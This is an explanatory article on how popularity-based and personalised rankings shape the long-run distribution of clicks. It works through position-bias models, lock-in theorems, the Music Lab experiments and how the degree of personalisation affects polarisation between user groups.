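# Personalised and non-personalised rankings and the long-run distribution of clicks

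## Rankings, clicks and what "long run" means

A ranking is an ordered list of items, such as search results, hotels, news stories or songs, that a website or app shows its users. People look at the top of a list more than at the bottom, so the order affects what they click. Many sites also base the order partly on earlier clicks, which creates a feedback loop in which past clicks affect what people see and therefore what they click next. Economists, computer scientists and probabilists have studied whether this loop concentrates clicks on a few items in the long run, whether those items are the best ones, and how much the outcome depends on chance at the start. The answers depend heavily on whose clicks affect whose list.

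### Ranking policies

A ranking policy is the rule that decides the order in which a user sees items. Under a non-personalised ranking, such as a bestseller list, everyone who arrives at a given moment sees the same order. A bestseller list is also a popularity ranking, which places items with more past clicks or sales higher. Users who share a list can have different preferences. In the model of *The few-get-richer* (2019), for example, all users share one list, but some prefer one class of items, such as left-leaning news sources, and others prefer the opposite class.

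A personalised ranking depends on the user. For example, an online shop might move running shoes up the page for someone who has just bought running shorts.

Popularity ranking by group lies between these two cases. Each group of users has its own list, but clicks from other groups can also count towards an item's score. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025) sets the weight of those clicks with λ, the degree of personalisation. A click from a group's own members adds 1 to the item's score in that group's list, and a click from outside adds 1 − λ. At λ = 0 all groups share one ranking, and at λ = 1 the rankings are fully separate.

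Suppose that left-leaning readers have clicked story A 40 times and story B 15 times, while right-leaning readers have clicked A 10 times and B 30 times. The scores are then:

| λ | Left readers' list | Right readers' list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A 50, B 45 | A 50, B 45 |
| 0.5 | A 45, B 30 | A 30, B 37.5 |
| 1 | A 40, B 15 | A 10, B 30 |

With no personalisation, everyone sees A first. The list for right-leaning readers flips once λ exceeds 0.2, so a small amount of personalisation can give two groups different lists.

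The distinction between personalised and non-personalised rankings also matters in law. Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to provide, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022).

### The click loop

With a popularity ranking, the loop has four steps:

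1. The site shows the items in order of their current scores. At the very start all scores are zero and the order is random.
2. A user arrives, looks at some of the list and clicks an item.
3. The site adds the click to that item's score, in every list where the click counts.
4. The site sorts the items again, and the next user sees the new order.

Some platforms add an engagement reward, η, to step 3, so that a click followed by a like or a share counts for more than a plain click. In large shops the loop usually runs more slowly and less visibly, because the clicks become training data for the next version of a statistical model. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (Dzhoha, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes this version at the fashion retailer Zalando. In both versions, step 3 gives a click that an item got because it was ranked first the same weight as a click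 it got on merit, so the record makes past rankings look closer to users' tastes than they were.

### Two models of a click

Position bias is the tendency to click an item more because it is ranked higher, whatever its merit. Working out what the loop does requires a formula for this bias, and two are common.

The first splits a click into two events. The user has to look at the item and, having looked, has to find it worth clicking. Dzhoha and colleagues use this "examination hypothesis" in its standard form:

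probability of a click at place k = probability of looking at place k × relevance

Relevance here means the probability that a user who looks at an item clicks it. Suppose 60% of users look at the first place and 30% at the second, and item A has relevance 0.2 and item B has relevance 0.3. If A is ranked first, it gets a click from 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of users, and B gets one from 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Although B is more relevant, A gets more clicks and so tends to stay first in a popularity ranking. If B is ranked first, it gets a click from 18% of users and A from 6%.

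In the second formula, the chance of a click decays exponentially with rank, so that, other things equal, an item is β times as likely to be clicked as the one a place below it. D'Ignazi and colleagues give the item at place r in a list of N items the weight β^(N − r), multiply that by how much the user's political group likes items of that kind, and divide by the sum over all items so that the probabilities add up to 1. In their first experiment, 432 participants saw lists of ten news items about the same event, in random order, and clicked exactly one item per list. From these clicks they estimated β at 1.09, with an error of about 0.01.

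That is a mild effect from one place to the next, but it accumulates. The top item in a list of ten is 1.09⁹ ≈ 2.2 times as likely to get the click as an equally appealing item at the bottom. Among three equally appealing items the click probabilities are about 36%, 33% and 31%. For arithmetic by hand a stronger bias is more convenient: with two equally appealing items and β = 1.5, the upper one gets 60% of the clicks and the lower one 40%. (This pair of items will come back.)

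In the examination model, a user who finds nothing relevant near the top of the list leaves, and the site loses a click. In the exponential model, as D'Ignazi and colleagues use it, everyone clicks exactly once, so position only moves clicks from one item to another. Many authors who use the examination model let attention fall as a power of the rank, which makes the proportional drop from place 1 to place 2 much larger than the drop from 9 to 10, whereas under exponential decay attention falls by the same proportion at every place. D'Ignazi and colleagues repeated their analysis with a power law and reached the same conclusions, so the choice of decay seems not to matter much, at least for their questions.

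### Does position itself cause clicks?

Items at the top of an ordinary site's ranking get more clicks, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to their position, because the site put them there expecting people to like them.

A field experiment at the travel agent Expedia avoids this problem. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches from November 2012 to June 2013. In about a third of these searches, Expedia listed the hotels in random order, so a hotel's place was unrelated to its quality. Hotels near the top still got more clicks. After adjustment for price, stars and other characteristics, a hotel in places 1 to 5 was about 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than one in place 21 or below. The advantage was 2.7 points for places 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for places 16 to 20. These differences are large, because only about 4.4% of the displayed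 hotels in the sample used for these estimates got a click.

When hotels were listed in random order, the share of clicks that ended in a purchase was about the same at every position. Under Expedia's own ranking, clicks on hotels near the top led to purchases more often, as one would expect if Expedia puts the more suitable hotels there. So position seems to change what people look at rather than how much they like it, as the examination model assumes.

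Ursu also investigated why people click less on hotels further down the list. Expedia reserves certain places for advertisements for unnamed discount hotels. Each advertisement pushes the next hotel down a place without changing its rank among the hotels. The displaced hotels got fewer clicks, which suggests that people click less further down because searching takes effort, rather than because they believe lower hotels are worse. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average effect of one place at $1.92, less than earlier estimates from data without randomisation.

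Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it oversampled those that ended in a purchase. The data therefore leave out people who looked at a random list and clicked nothing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to all users. The direction is much more likely to hold, because the comparison is between positions in randomly ordered lists. The experiment does not test the whole feedback loop between rankings and clicks, because users' clicks did not reorder the random lists.

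### Three things called "the long-run distribution"

People use this phrase for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

When a site shuffles a list afresh for every user, each item's long-run share of clicks is the same every time the process is repeated. With two equally appealing items, each share approaches one half, just as the share of heads does whenever a fair coin is tossed for long enough.

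Limiting click shares can differ from run to run, as Pólya's urn illustrates. You start with one red and one black ball in an urn, then repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles down in every run, but to a different number each time, and every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After three draws, the number of red draws is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability one quarter each. (For a fair coin the probabilities would be 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8.) The average over many runs is one half, the same as for the coin, so you can't tell the two cases apart from that average.

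A popularity ranking resembles an urn in which the chance of drawing a colour depends only on the order of the colours, not on how far ahead each one is. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) proves that, under a suitable reinforcement condition, this order stops changing with probability 1, which is called lock-in. For the pair of items with β = 1.5, one item then ends up with 60% of the clicks and the other with 40%. Chance determines which one gets the 60%, since every order is equally likely to be the final one when items are alike (*Ranking with Popularity Bias*, 2023).

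Whether the start matters can hinge on how strongly attention follows the ranking. Germano and Sobbrio (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, model a search engine that gives each website a score instead of a place. A user's attention to a website is proportional to the score raised to a power α, and the scores then drift towards the shares of clicks. Take two websites with the same content and scores of 0.6 and 0.4:

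- With α = 0.5 the clicks split about 55 to 45. The gap between the scores shrinks, and the two websites end up level wherever they started.
- With α = 2 the clicks split about 69 to 31. The gap grows, and the initial leader keeps its lead.

Germano and Sobbrio replace random clicks with their averages, so their result strictly concerns the initial scores, not lucky early clicks. But a few lucky clicks at the start amount to a different set of initial scores.

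**Stationary distribution.** Suppose you have two coins on a table, and at each step you pick one at random and toss it again. The number of heads keeps moving between 0, 1 and 2, and in the long run it spends a quarter of the time at 0, half at 1 and a quarter at 2. These probabilities are called the stationary distribution because if the process starts with them, they stay the same at every later step. The mixing time is the number of steps the process needs to get close to this distribution from some other start.

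A ranking behaves like the coins if old clicks eventually stop counting. The extreme case is a list that puts the most recently clicked item first. With the same two items and β = 1.5, the upper item stays on top with probability 0.6 at each click. In the long run, each item is on top half the time and gets half the clicks. So two sites with identical items and users can end up with different splits, a permanent 60 to 40 if the site counts all clicks and 50 to 50 if it counts only the last one. Real sites that count the last week or month are somewhere in between, and with a long window the order may stay the same for so long that it looks permanent.

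### Individual and aggregate diversity

Individual diversity is how varied one user's clicks are, while aggregate diversity is how evenly all users' clicks together are spread over the items. Evenness is usually measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get the same number of clicks and approaches 1 when a single item out of many gets them all. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between click counts over all ordered pairs of items, divided by 2 × (number of items)² × (average clicks per item).

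Take four users, four items and two clicks per user:

| | Clicks | Different items per user | Total clicks per item | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared list | everyone clicks A and B once | 2 | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Personal lists | each user clicks one item twice, a different item for each user | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |

When personal lists replace the shared one, each user sees less variety (individual diversity falls), but use spreads more evenly across the catalogue (aggregate diversity rises).

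*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports an A/B test on a news site, which assigned users at random to one of two versions. Clicks by readers who got personalised recommendations had a lower Gini coefficient over the site's sections, meaning that their combined clicks were spread more evenly over politics, sport and so on. This result is equally compatible with each reader exploring more sections and with each reader staying inside one, as long as different readers stay in different sections.

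## How one shared popularity ranking locks in an order

Suppose a site shows everyone the same list, sorted by all-time clicks. If users like all the items equally, chance alone determines the final order. Most lists hold items of unequal merit, so it matters whether a bad early order can last. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic answer this question in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, using a model that includes almost nothing except the order of the list.

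### Which orders can last

In the model, each item has a count. When a user arrives, each count goes up by a random amount, which for clicks is 0 or 1. The probabilities of these increases depend only on the current order of the items.

An item's click rate under a given order is the average number of clicks it gets per user. In the examination model, this is the probability that a user looks at the item's position times the item's relevance.

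The main assumption is that being ahead helps. It doesn't have to help every item, and the precise condition is weaker than one might expect. For every pair of items, at least one of these has to hold:

- Whichever of the two is ahead has the higher click rate, however the other items are ordered.
- One of them, say A, has the higher click rate whenever it is ahead of B, and when the two are level it has some chance of pulling ahead.

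(Pairs whose counts always rise together are exempt, which hardly matters for clicks.) The examination model always meets this condition if users are more likely to look at higher places. When the more relevant of two items is ahead, it has both the better place and the higher relevance, so its click rate is higher. The condition does not require the less relevant item to do well when it is ahead.

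Under this assumption, and if the increases have finite variance, the order eventually stops changing with probability 1, whatever the starting counts. Each item's clicks per user then approach its click rate under the final order, so its share of all clicks approaches that rate divided by the sum of all items' rates.

The theorem does not determine which order freezes. An order can freeze if and only if the click rates fall strictly from top to bottom while the site shows it. If a lower item had a higher rate than an item above it, it would catch up. If two neighbours had equal rates, the lead of one over the other would be a random walk without drift, which is certain to return to zero. When the rates fall strictly, a large enough lead has a positive chance of lasting for ever.

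The test is easy to apply because it only compares neighbouring items. In the examination model, a better item can stay stuck just below a worse one if its advantage in relevance is smaller than the drop in attention between the two places. If attention falls as 1/k, where k is the place, larger errors can last near the top of the list than lower down. Attention halves from place 1 to place 2, so the second item must be at least twice as relevant as the first to be sure of not getting stuck there. From place 9 to place 10 attention falls by only a tenth, so the tenth item needs to be only about 11% more relevant than the ninth.

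Under exponential decay, the factor is the same at every place. D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated it at 1.09 for their news lists, so an item that is more than 9% more appealing than the one just above it can't stay below it forever. Small errors can still add up. If each item in a list of ten is 8% more appealing than the one above, the order passes the test even though it is completely reversed and the bottom item is about twice as appealing as the top one.

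The proof uses the fact that a random walk with upward drift has a positive chance of never falling back to where it started. Let A and B be two items, where A has the higher click rate whenever it is ahead. While A is ahead, its lead grows on average with every user. This drift may change as the other items change order, but a finite list has only finitely many orders. So there is a single number ε > 0 such that each time A goes ahead of B, it stays ahead for good with probability at least ε, however late this happens. The chance that A takes the lead and loses it m times is then at most (1 − ε)^m, which goes to zero as m grows. The clause about ties rules out the remaining case, in which A keeps drawing level with B without ever passing it. So with probability 1, each pair changes places only finitely often, and the whole order is fixed after the last swap.

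Without this condition, the order can fail to lock in. Suppose a site puts the less clicked of two equally appealing items on top, and the upper item gets 60% of the clicks. The item with more clicks then always gains them more slowly than the other, so the order never settles. An older theorem by Hill and colleagues, discussed in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, shows that each item ends up with half of the clicks in this case.

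### Two items, worked through

Suppose a site has two items, with relevance 0.5 for item 1 and 0.4 for item 2. Every user looks at the top place, and 60% also look at the second. Users decide about each item separately, so they may click both, one or neither. When the click counts are equal, the site picks the top item at random for each user, with equal chances.

The lead grows when a user clicks only the leader and shrinks when a user clicks only the other item. With item 1 on top, for example, the lead grows with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.38.

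| Item on top | Click rate of item 1 | Click rate of item 2 | Lead grows | Lead shrinks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Item 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

In both rows, the top item has the higher click rate, so both orders pass the test and either can become final, including the wrong one.

Suppose an item leads by one click, and each user increases the lead by one click with probability a and reduces it by one click with probability b, where b is smaller than a. Let z be the probability that the lead ever disappears. The next user who changes the lead either removes it, with probability b/(a + b), or raises it to two clicks, with probability a/(a + b). To lose a two-click lead, the item has to lose a one-click lead twice, which has probability z². So z = b/(a + b) + z² × a/(a + b), and the solution that applies is z = b/a. Item 1 therefore keeps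 a one-click lead for good with probability 1 − 0.12/0.38 = 68.4%, and item 2 with probability 1 − 0.18/0.28 = 35.7%.

When the two items are tied, each user puts item 1 ahead with probability (0.38 + 0.18)/2 = 0.28 and item 2 ahead with probability (0.12 + 0.28)/2 = 0.20. Item 1 is therefore the next to lead in 58.3% of cases, and item 2 in 41.7%.

From each tie, item 1 takes a permanent lead with probability 58.3% × 68.4% = 39.9%, and item 2 with probability 41.7% × 35.7% = 14.9%. In the remaining 45.2% of cases, the counts tie again and the process restarts. So item 2, the worse item, ends up permanently ahead in 14.9/(14.9 + 39.9), or about 27%, of runs.

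Early clicks matter a great deal. Item 2 wins in the end only 9% of the time if item 1 takes the first lead, but 53% of the time if item 2 does. Later clicks matter much less. Once item 2 leads by ten, the chance that item 1 ever overtakes it for good is below 1%. In 55% of runs, the counts are never level again after the first lead.

After 10,000 users, item 1 has about 5,000 clicks if it finished on top and about 3,000 if it didn't. Within either outcome, the standard deviation is only about 50 clicks. Someone who saw a single run would find the click shares very stable and could easily mistake them for a measure of what users like. Item 2 has 57% of the clicks in a run where it finishes on top.

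The size of the position bias determines how much of this can happen. With everything else the same, the results are:

| Share of users who look at the second place | Runs in which the worse item stays on top |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 41% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 60% | 27% |
| 70% | 18% |
| 80% or more | 0% |

The cut-off is 80% because, when 80% of users look at the second place, item 1 gets as many clicks there (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 per user) as item 2 gets in first place. If 90% of users look at the second place, item 1 has a click rate of 0.45 there, against item 2's 0.40 in first place, so only the right order can last. If item 2 leads by ten clicks, item 1 closes the gap by 0.05 clicks per user on average and takes about 200 users to catch up.

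A site can also give an item a head start. If every item can get clicks under every order, each order that passes the test can lock in with positive probability from any starting counts. No finite head start therefore makes the outcome certain, though it can come close. Giving item 1 three extra clicks at the start cuts the chance that item 2 wins from 27% to 0.9%, while giving item 2 three extra clicks raises it to 81%.

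The theorem also covers cascade models, in which users read down the list and stop at the first item they find relevant. With the same two relevances, both orders again pass the test, and the worse item stays on top in about 24% of runs. In this model, lock-in changes which item gets the clicks but not the total number, because a user clicks whenever at least one item is relevant, which happens for 70% of users under either order.

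Under the examination model, a wrong order does reduce clicks, from 0.74 per user to 0.70. In *Ranking with Popularity Bias*, Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues measure this kind of loss as regret, the gap between the total benefit to users under the best possible ranking policy and under the one in use. They show that a popularity ranking has linear regret, which means that the gap grows in proportion to the number of users. In the example, a run that freezes in the wrong order loses 4 clicks per 100 users for ever, because further clicks only confirm the order. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that a ranking policy has to explore, that is, to show items whose merit it hasn't yet established. Randomised rankings are one way to do this.

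### Scores instead of places

In Germano and Sobbrio's search engine, unlike in the process above, the size of a lead affects the next user, because the attention a website gets depends on its score raised to the power α. After each search, the website's new score is a weighted average of its old score and the probability that the searcher clicked it.

If two websites have the same content and scores x and y, with x larger, the ratio of their click probabilities is (x/y)^α. The update moves the ratio of their scores towards this value, so the score ratio grows if (x/y)^α > x/y, which is true exactly when α > 1. At the threshold α = 1 the two ratios are equal, and websites that start with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 keep that split permanently.

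Two of Germano and Sobbrio's propositions contradict each other at α = 1. Proposition 6 in the 2018 version of their paper includes α = 1 among the cases where a website's long-run click probability does not depend on the initial scores. Proposition 7 states that at α = 1 the ratio between two websites with the same content stays constant, so the initial scores do matter. The August 2019 version repeats both. The calculation above supports Proposition 7, as does a numerical example in the 2018 appendix, where 20 websites start with scores between 0.04 and 0.06 and keep their starting ratios at α = 1.

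The exact result is this:

- If α < 1, the initial scores have no effect in the long run, and websites with the same content end up level.
- If α = 1, the combined share of all websites with the same content doesn't depend on the initial scores, but its division among those websites keeps the initial ratios.
- If α > 1, initial advantages grow, and the long-run shares can depend on where the scores started.

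The long-run split of clicks also depends on the items' relevance. Let item 1 have relevance 0.5 and item 2 have relevance 0.4, with each item's click probability proportional to its relevance times its score to the power α. If both scores start positive, item 1 ends up with 61% of the clicks at α = 0.5 and all of them at α = 1, where its small advantage in relevance compounds. At α = 2, the outcome depends on the starting scores. Item 1 takes all the clicks if it starts with more than 44.4% of the total score, and item 2 takes them all if item 1 starts with less. Item 2 needs a larger head start when α is only slightly above 1. At α = 1.1, it wins only if it starts with more than 90% of the total score.

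Long-run click shares can differ considerably between the two models even when both lock in. With scores and α > 1, one of the two items ends up with all the clicks. When items are ranked in fixed places, the lower-ranked item keeps a substantial share (32% or 43% in the worked example), because 60% of users still look at the second place however far behind its item is. Fixed places also make the first few clicks more important, since a single click is enough to swap two items, whereas in Germano and Sobbrio's model the effect of any one search on the scores shrinks towards zero.

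### When users can see the counts

So far users have responded to an item's position in the ranking and its quality. Many sites also display the number of views, sales or likes, and people may choose a popular item because it is popular. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* distinguishes two reasons for this. A user may take popularity as a hint about quality when quality is hard to judge beforehand, as with a film. Or the user may benefit from the popularity itself, for example because a song is more fun to talk about when friends also know it.

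Tennenholtz and colleagues model an item's attraction as the sum of terms for its quality, its popularity and its place in the ranking. The probability of choosing the item is proportional to the exponential of that sum, and choosing nothing has weight 1. The popularity term rises with the number of past selections until it reaches a ceiling.

Besides lock-in, popularity's effect on choices makes it harder to learn an item's quality from clicks. If an item alone in the neutral place has a quality term of 0.2 and a popularity term that has reached its ceiling of 0.6, users choose it with probability e^0.8/(1 + e^0.8), or about 69%. An item with quality 0.6 has the same probability once its popularity term reaches a ceiling of 0.2. From then on, a site can't tell the two apart however many more clicks it collects, though a user who cares about quality should prefer the second. Tennenholtz and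 colleagues prove that in general a site can't recover quality from clicks when popularity affects choices in this way, but they give an algorithm that succeeds when users and lists vary enough for the two terms to be estimated separately.

In the examination model, by contrast, a site that knows how attention falls with position can work out relevance by dividing each item's click rate by the attention its position gets. Lock-in in this model comes from using raw click counts, not from missing information. The best-known experiment bearing on which model real users more closely follow is Music Lab.

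### Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands, rate them and download them for free. Most of the visitors came from a website for teenagers. Music Lab assigned some visitors at random to an independent group, who saw no information about other people's choices. This group's downloads served as a measure of each song's appeal.

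The site assigned everyone else to one of eight parallel worlds. Visitors to a world saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, had the same songs and drew on the same population, so differences between worlds could only come from chance and the effect of the feedback on chance differences. An ordinary market has only one history, so researchers can't see how else it might have gone.

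There were two experiments, with roughly 7,000 visitors each and about 700 in each world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions, so visitors could respond to the download counts but the counts didn't affect the layout. In the second, they appeared in a single column, sorted by downloads in the eight worlds, so visitors there saw a shared popularity ranking with visible counts.

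In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in the worlds than in the independent group, and the same song did better in some worlds than in others. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest had a wide range of outcomes. In a 2007 *New York Times Magazine* article, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 songs in appeal but finished first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five most appealing had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five of a given world.

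This is roughly what we would expect from the test for final orders. A song that is much better than its neighbours can't stay below them, but a great many orders of similarly appealing songs pass the test. With only about 700 visitors spread over 48 songs, the experiment shows that identical worlds develop different orders, but not that those orders had stopped changing. Comparing the two experiments also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of sorting, because the second changed the layout from a grid to a column and used different visitors.

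In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data, separating the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it after listening. The counts and the positions affected which songs people listened to, but once someone was listening, other people's choices made little difference to whether they downloaded the song. This supports the examination model, if listening is treated as looking and the chance of a download after listening as relevance. It also suggests that visitors used popularity mainly as a hint about what to try.

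In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) tested whether a false start would last among real people, using 12,207 visitors. After an initial period, they inverted the download counts in some worlds, so that the least popular song appeared the most popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false popularity partly became real, but the very best songs recovered over time. Visitors to the inverted worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall.

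Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, draws a more optimistic conclusion from earlier experiments of this kind. He argues that a mismatch between popularity and quality usually corrects itself because social influence is too weak to sustain it. In terms of the two-item example, most real cases would then be ones where more than 80% of users look at the second place. The recovery of the best songs fits this view. But the 80% threshold assumes relevances of 0.5 and 0.4, and it rises when the items are closer in quality. With relevances of 0.5 and 0.48, the worse item can stay on top unless at least 96% of users look at the second place.

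## What changes as one ranking is split into several

When a site shows everyone the same list, an order that locks in affects all users, including those who would have preferred a different one. Giving each group its own list avoids this, but chance early clicks can then mislead each group separately. The degree of personalisation, λ, ranges from one shared list to separate lists. The long-run distribution of clicks doesn't always change smoothly with λ, and the same λ can have quite different effects depending on how much the groups' tastes differ.

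### How λ mixes the groups' clicks

The rule by which a click from outside the group adds only 1 − λ to an item's score has an earlier form in the search engine model of Germano and Sobbrio. There, users belong to one of two groups, A and B, and the search engine keeps a separate list of scores for each. A search still moves a website's score in a group's list part of the way towards the searcher's click probability, but the size of the step now depends on who searched:

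- 1/(κ + 1) if the searcher belongs to the group
- (1 − λ)/(κ + 1 − λ) if the searcher belongs to the other group

κ sets how persistent the scores are. Suppose κ = 9, a website has a score of 0.40 in A's list, and the next searcher clicks it with probability 0.60. A searcher from A moves the score a tenth of the way towards 0.60, to 0.42. At λ = 0.5, a searcher from B moves it only 5.3% of the way, to about 0.411, and at λ = 1 a searcher from B doesn't move it at all.

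When κ is large, a search from outside counts almost exactly 1 − λ times as much as one from inside, so the two forms of the rule agree in the long run. With two groups of equal size, a group's own clicks then have weight 1/(2 − λ) in its list, and the other group's clicks have weight (1 − λ)/(2 − λ). At λ = 0.5 these weights are two thirds and one third. At λ = 0.9 the other group's clicks have about 9% of the weight.

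The same λ also means less personalisation when a site divides its users into more groups. D'Ignazi and colleagues have three (left, centre and right). If three groups are equally large, a group's own clicks have a weight of 1/(3 − 2λ), which is only a half at λ = 0.5. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), return to two groups, left and right, and use the same 1 − λ weight for clicks from the other side.

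### The gap between two groups

In Germano and Sobbrio's model, users want the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to vaccinate a child, and each website gives one of the two answers. Every user has a hunch about the answer and an impression of what most websites say. A user puts weight γ on websites that agree with the hunch and 1 − γ on websites that agree with the perceived majority. The two groups differ only in γ.

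The gap is the absolute difference between A and B in the probability that a late user clicks a website with the majority answer. If the probability is 70% for A and 55% for B, the gap is 15 percentage points. Germano and Sobbrio call this belief polarisation, although it measures clicks. They assume that people absorb what they read, and the gap reflects beliefs only if that is true.

Under their Proposition 4, the gap between two groups of equal size grows with λ. A user's clicks depend on the user's taste and on the scores in the list. Under a shared list, the scores push both groups in the same direction, so only taste separates them. As λ rises, each list reflects its own group's taste more closely, and the scores start to add to the gap that taste creates.

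The proof in their appendix makes this more precise. In the limit, a website's score in each list is the mix of the two groups' click probabilities with the weights given above. Subtracting one list from the other gives:

difference between the lists = λ/(2 − λ) × difference between the groups' clicks

The factor is 0 at λ = 0, one third at λ = 0.5, two thirds at λ = 0.8 and 1 at λ = 1. So at λ = 0.5, the lists differ by only a third as much as the clicks do.

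The proof then also treats the groups' values of γ as if they were mixed in these proportions. Taken literally, this would close the gap completely at λ = 0. But two groups with different values of γ click differently even when they see the same list, so the formula is exact for the lists but only roughly right for the clicks.

A small numerical example agrees with the direction of the result. Suppose group A has relevance 0.6 for item 1 and 0.2 for item 2, and group B has the reverse. Each user clicks one item, with probability proportional to relevance times score (α = 1). With one shared list, the two scores settle at one half each. Item 1 then gets 75% of group A's clicks and 25% of group B's, a gap of 50 points. At λ = 0.5, item 1's score settles at about 0.61 in A's list and 0.39 in B's, and the gap is 65 points. At λ = 1 the gap reaches 100 points because, as in the earlier example,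 when α = 1 the more relevant item gets all the clicks in its group's list.

D'Ignazi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in simulations of ten news items. They gave each item and each simulated user a political stance from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). They measured polarisation as the average stance of the items that right-leaning users clicked minus the average stance of those that left-leaning users clicked. For each combination of λ and the engagement reward η, they ran 1,000 simulations with 250 users each. Polarisation rose with λ over the whole range. In all four simulated topics, full personalisation without an engagement reward led to more polarisation than a large engagement reward without personalisation. Their explanation is that clicks on like-minded news move the ranking more when fewer clicks from the other side offset them.

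Those are averages over many runs, though. In a ranked list with fixed places, the average rises smoothly with λ, but each run ends in one of a few very different states.

### Opposed tastes in a ranked list

Take the same two groups, equally large, and put them in the examination model, with 60% of users again looking at the second place. (This example does not come from the papers above. It combines their λ rule with the earlier two-item lock-in.)

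With one shared list, each item has an average relevance of 0.4. The top item gets 0.4 clicks per user and the other gets 0.24, for a total of 0.64. Neither item has an advantage at the start, so chance determines which one ends up on top with 62.5% of all clicks.

With separate lists, only one order can last in each group. If A's list had item 2 on top, item 1 would still get 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 clicks per user in second place, against 0.2 for item 2, and would catch up. So A's list ends with item 1 on top and B's with item 2. Each group gives 83% of its clicks to its favourite. Across both groups, each item gets half of the clicks, and users make 0.72 clicks on average.

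Sharing one list reduces clicks in only one group. If the shared list has item 1 on top, users in A make 0.72 clicks each, as many as with a list of their own, while users in B make 0.56.

For intermediate values of λ, we need to work out which arrangements of the two lists can last. The table shows how many more clicks item 1 gets than item 2 per user, depending on which item the user sees on top.

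| Item on top of the user's list | User from A | User from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item 1 | 0.60 − 0.12 = +0.48 | 0.20 − 0.36 = −0.16 |
| Item 2 | 0.36 − 0.20 = +0.16 | 0.12 − 0.60 = −0.48 |

Now let one user from each group arrive. In A's list, item 1's lead changes on average by the number for the user from A plus 1 − λ times the number for the user from B. In B's list the weights are the other way round. This gives three cases:

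- **Item 1 on top of both lists.** In A's list its lead always grows. In B's list the lead changes by 0.48(1 − λ) − 0.16, which is positive only if λ is below two thirds. The same holds, with the groups swapped, for item 2 on top of both lists.
- **Each group's favourite on top of its own list.** Both leads grow by 0.48 − 0.48(1 − λ) = 0.48λ, so this can last for any λ above 0.
- **Each group's favourite in second place.** The leads shrink by 0.16λ, so this can't last for any λ above 0.

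If λ is two thirds or more, the lists always end up separated. If λ is between 0 and two thirds, they can end up separated or in a common order, depending on the early clicks. The convergence theorem in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* covers one set of counts, but its proof compares two items at a time, so it also applies to two lists. Whenever item 1 leads in A's list, its lead grows on average regardless of B's list, and the same holds for item 2 in B's list. Each list therefore eventually stops changing.

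For any λ between 0 and 1, if the first user to click chooses only one item, that item goes to the top of both lists. Suppose λ = 0.5 and a user from A clicks item 1, which then leads by 1 in A's list and by 0.5 in B's. If a user from B clicks item 2 next, item 2 leads B's list by 0.5 and item 1 still leads A's list, also by 0.5, so the lists now have different items on top. If instead two more users from A click item 1 before anyone from B clicks, its lead in B's list grows to 1.5, and it then takes two clicks on item 2 from B to reverse that.

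The size of the drifts roughly indicates which outcome is more likely. At λ = 0.1, item 1's lead in B's list grows by 0.27 per pair of users when it is on top of both lists, whereas separated lists move apart by 0.05 per pair. At λ = 0.5 the corresponding drifts are 0.08 and 0.24, and at λ = 1/3 they are equal. Finding the actual probabilities would require a simulation.

The gap between the groups, measured as the difference in the share of their clicks that goes to item 1, behaves very differently in the two models:

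| λ | Gap with scores (α = 1) | Gap with ranked places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 points | 48 points |
| 0.25 | 56 | 48 or 67 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 48 or 67 |
| 0.75 | 79 | 67 |
| 1 | 100 | 67 |

If every user looked at both positions, group A would give 75% of its clicks to item 1 and group B 25%, a gap of 50 points due to taste alone. A common order makes the gap slightly smaller, and separate lists make it larger. In the ranked list, λ doesn't change the gap within either arrangement, only which arrangements can last and how likely each is.

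D'Ignazi and colleagues' smooth curves are compatible with such jumps. A list of ten items has many neighbouring pairs, each with its own threshold, and averaging over 1,000 runs blurs any remaining jumps. Their runs also end after 250 users, when the averages have levelled off but some orders could still change.

The threshold of two thirds depends on the position bias:

| Share of users who look at the second place | Values of λ at which a common order can last |
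| --- | --- |
| 30% | all |
| 40% | below 0.92 |
| 60% | below 0.67 |
| 80% | below 0.36 |
| 90% | below 0.19 |

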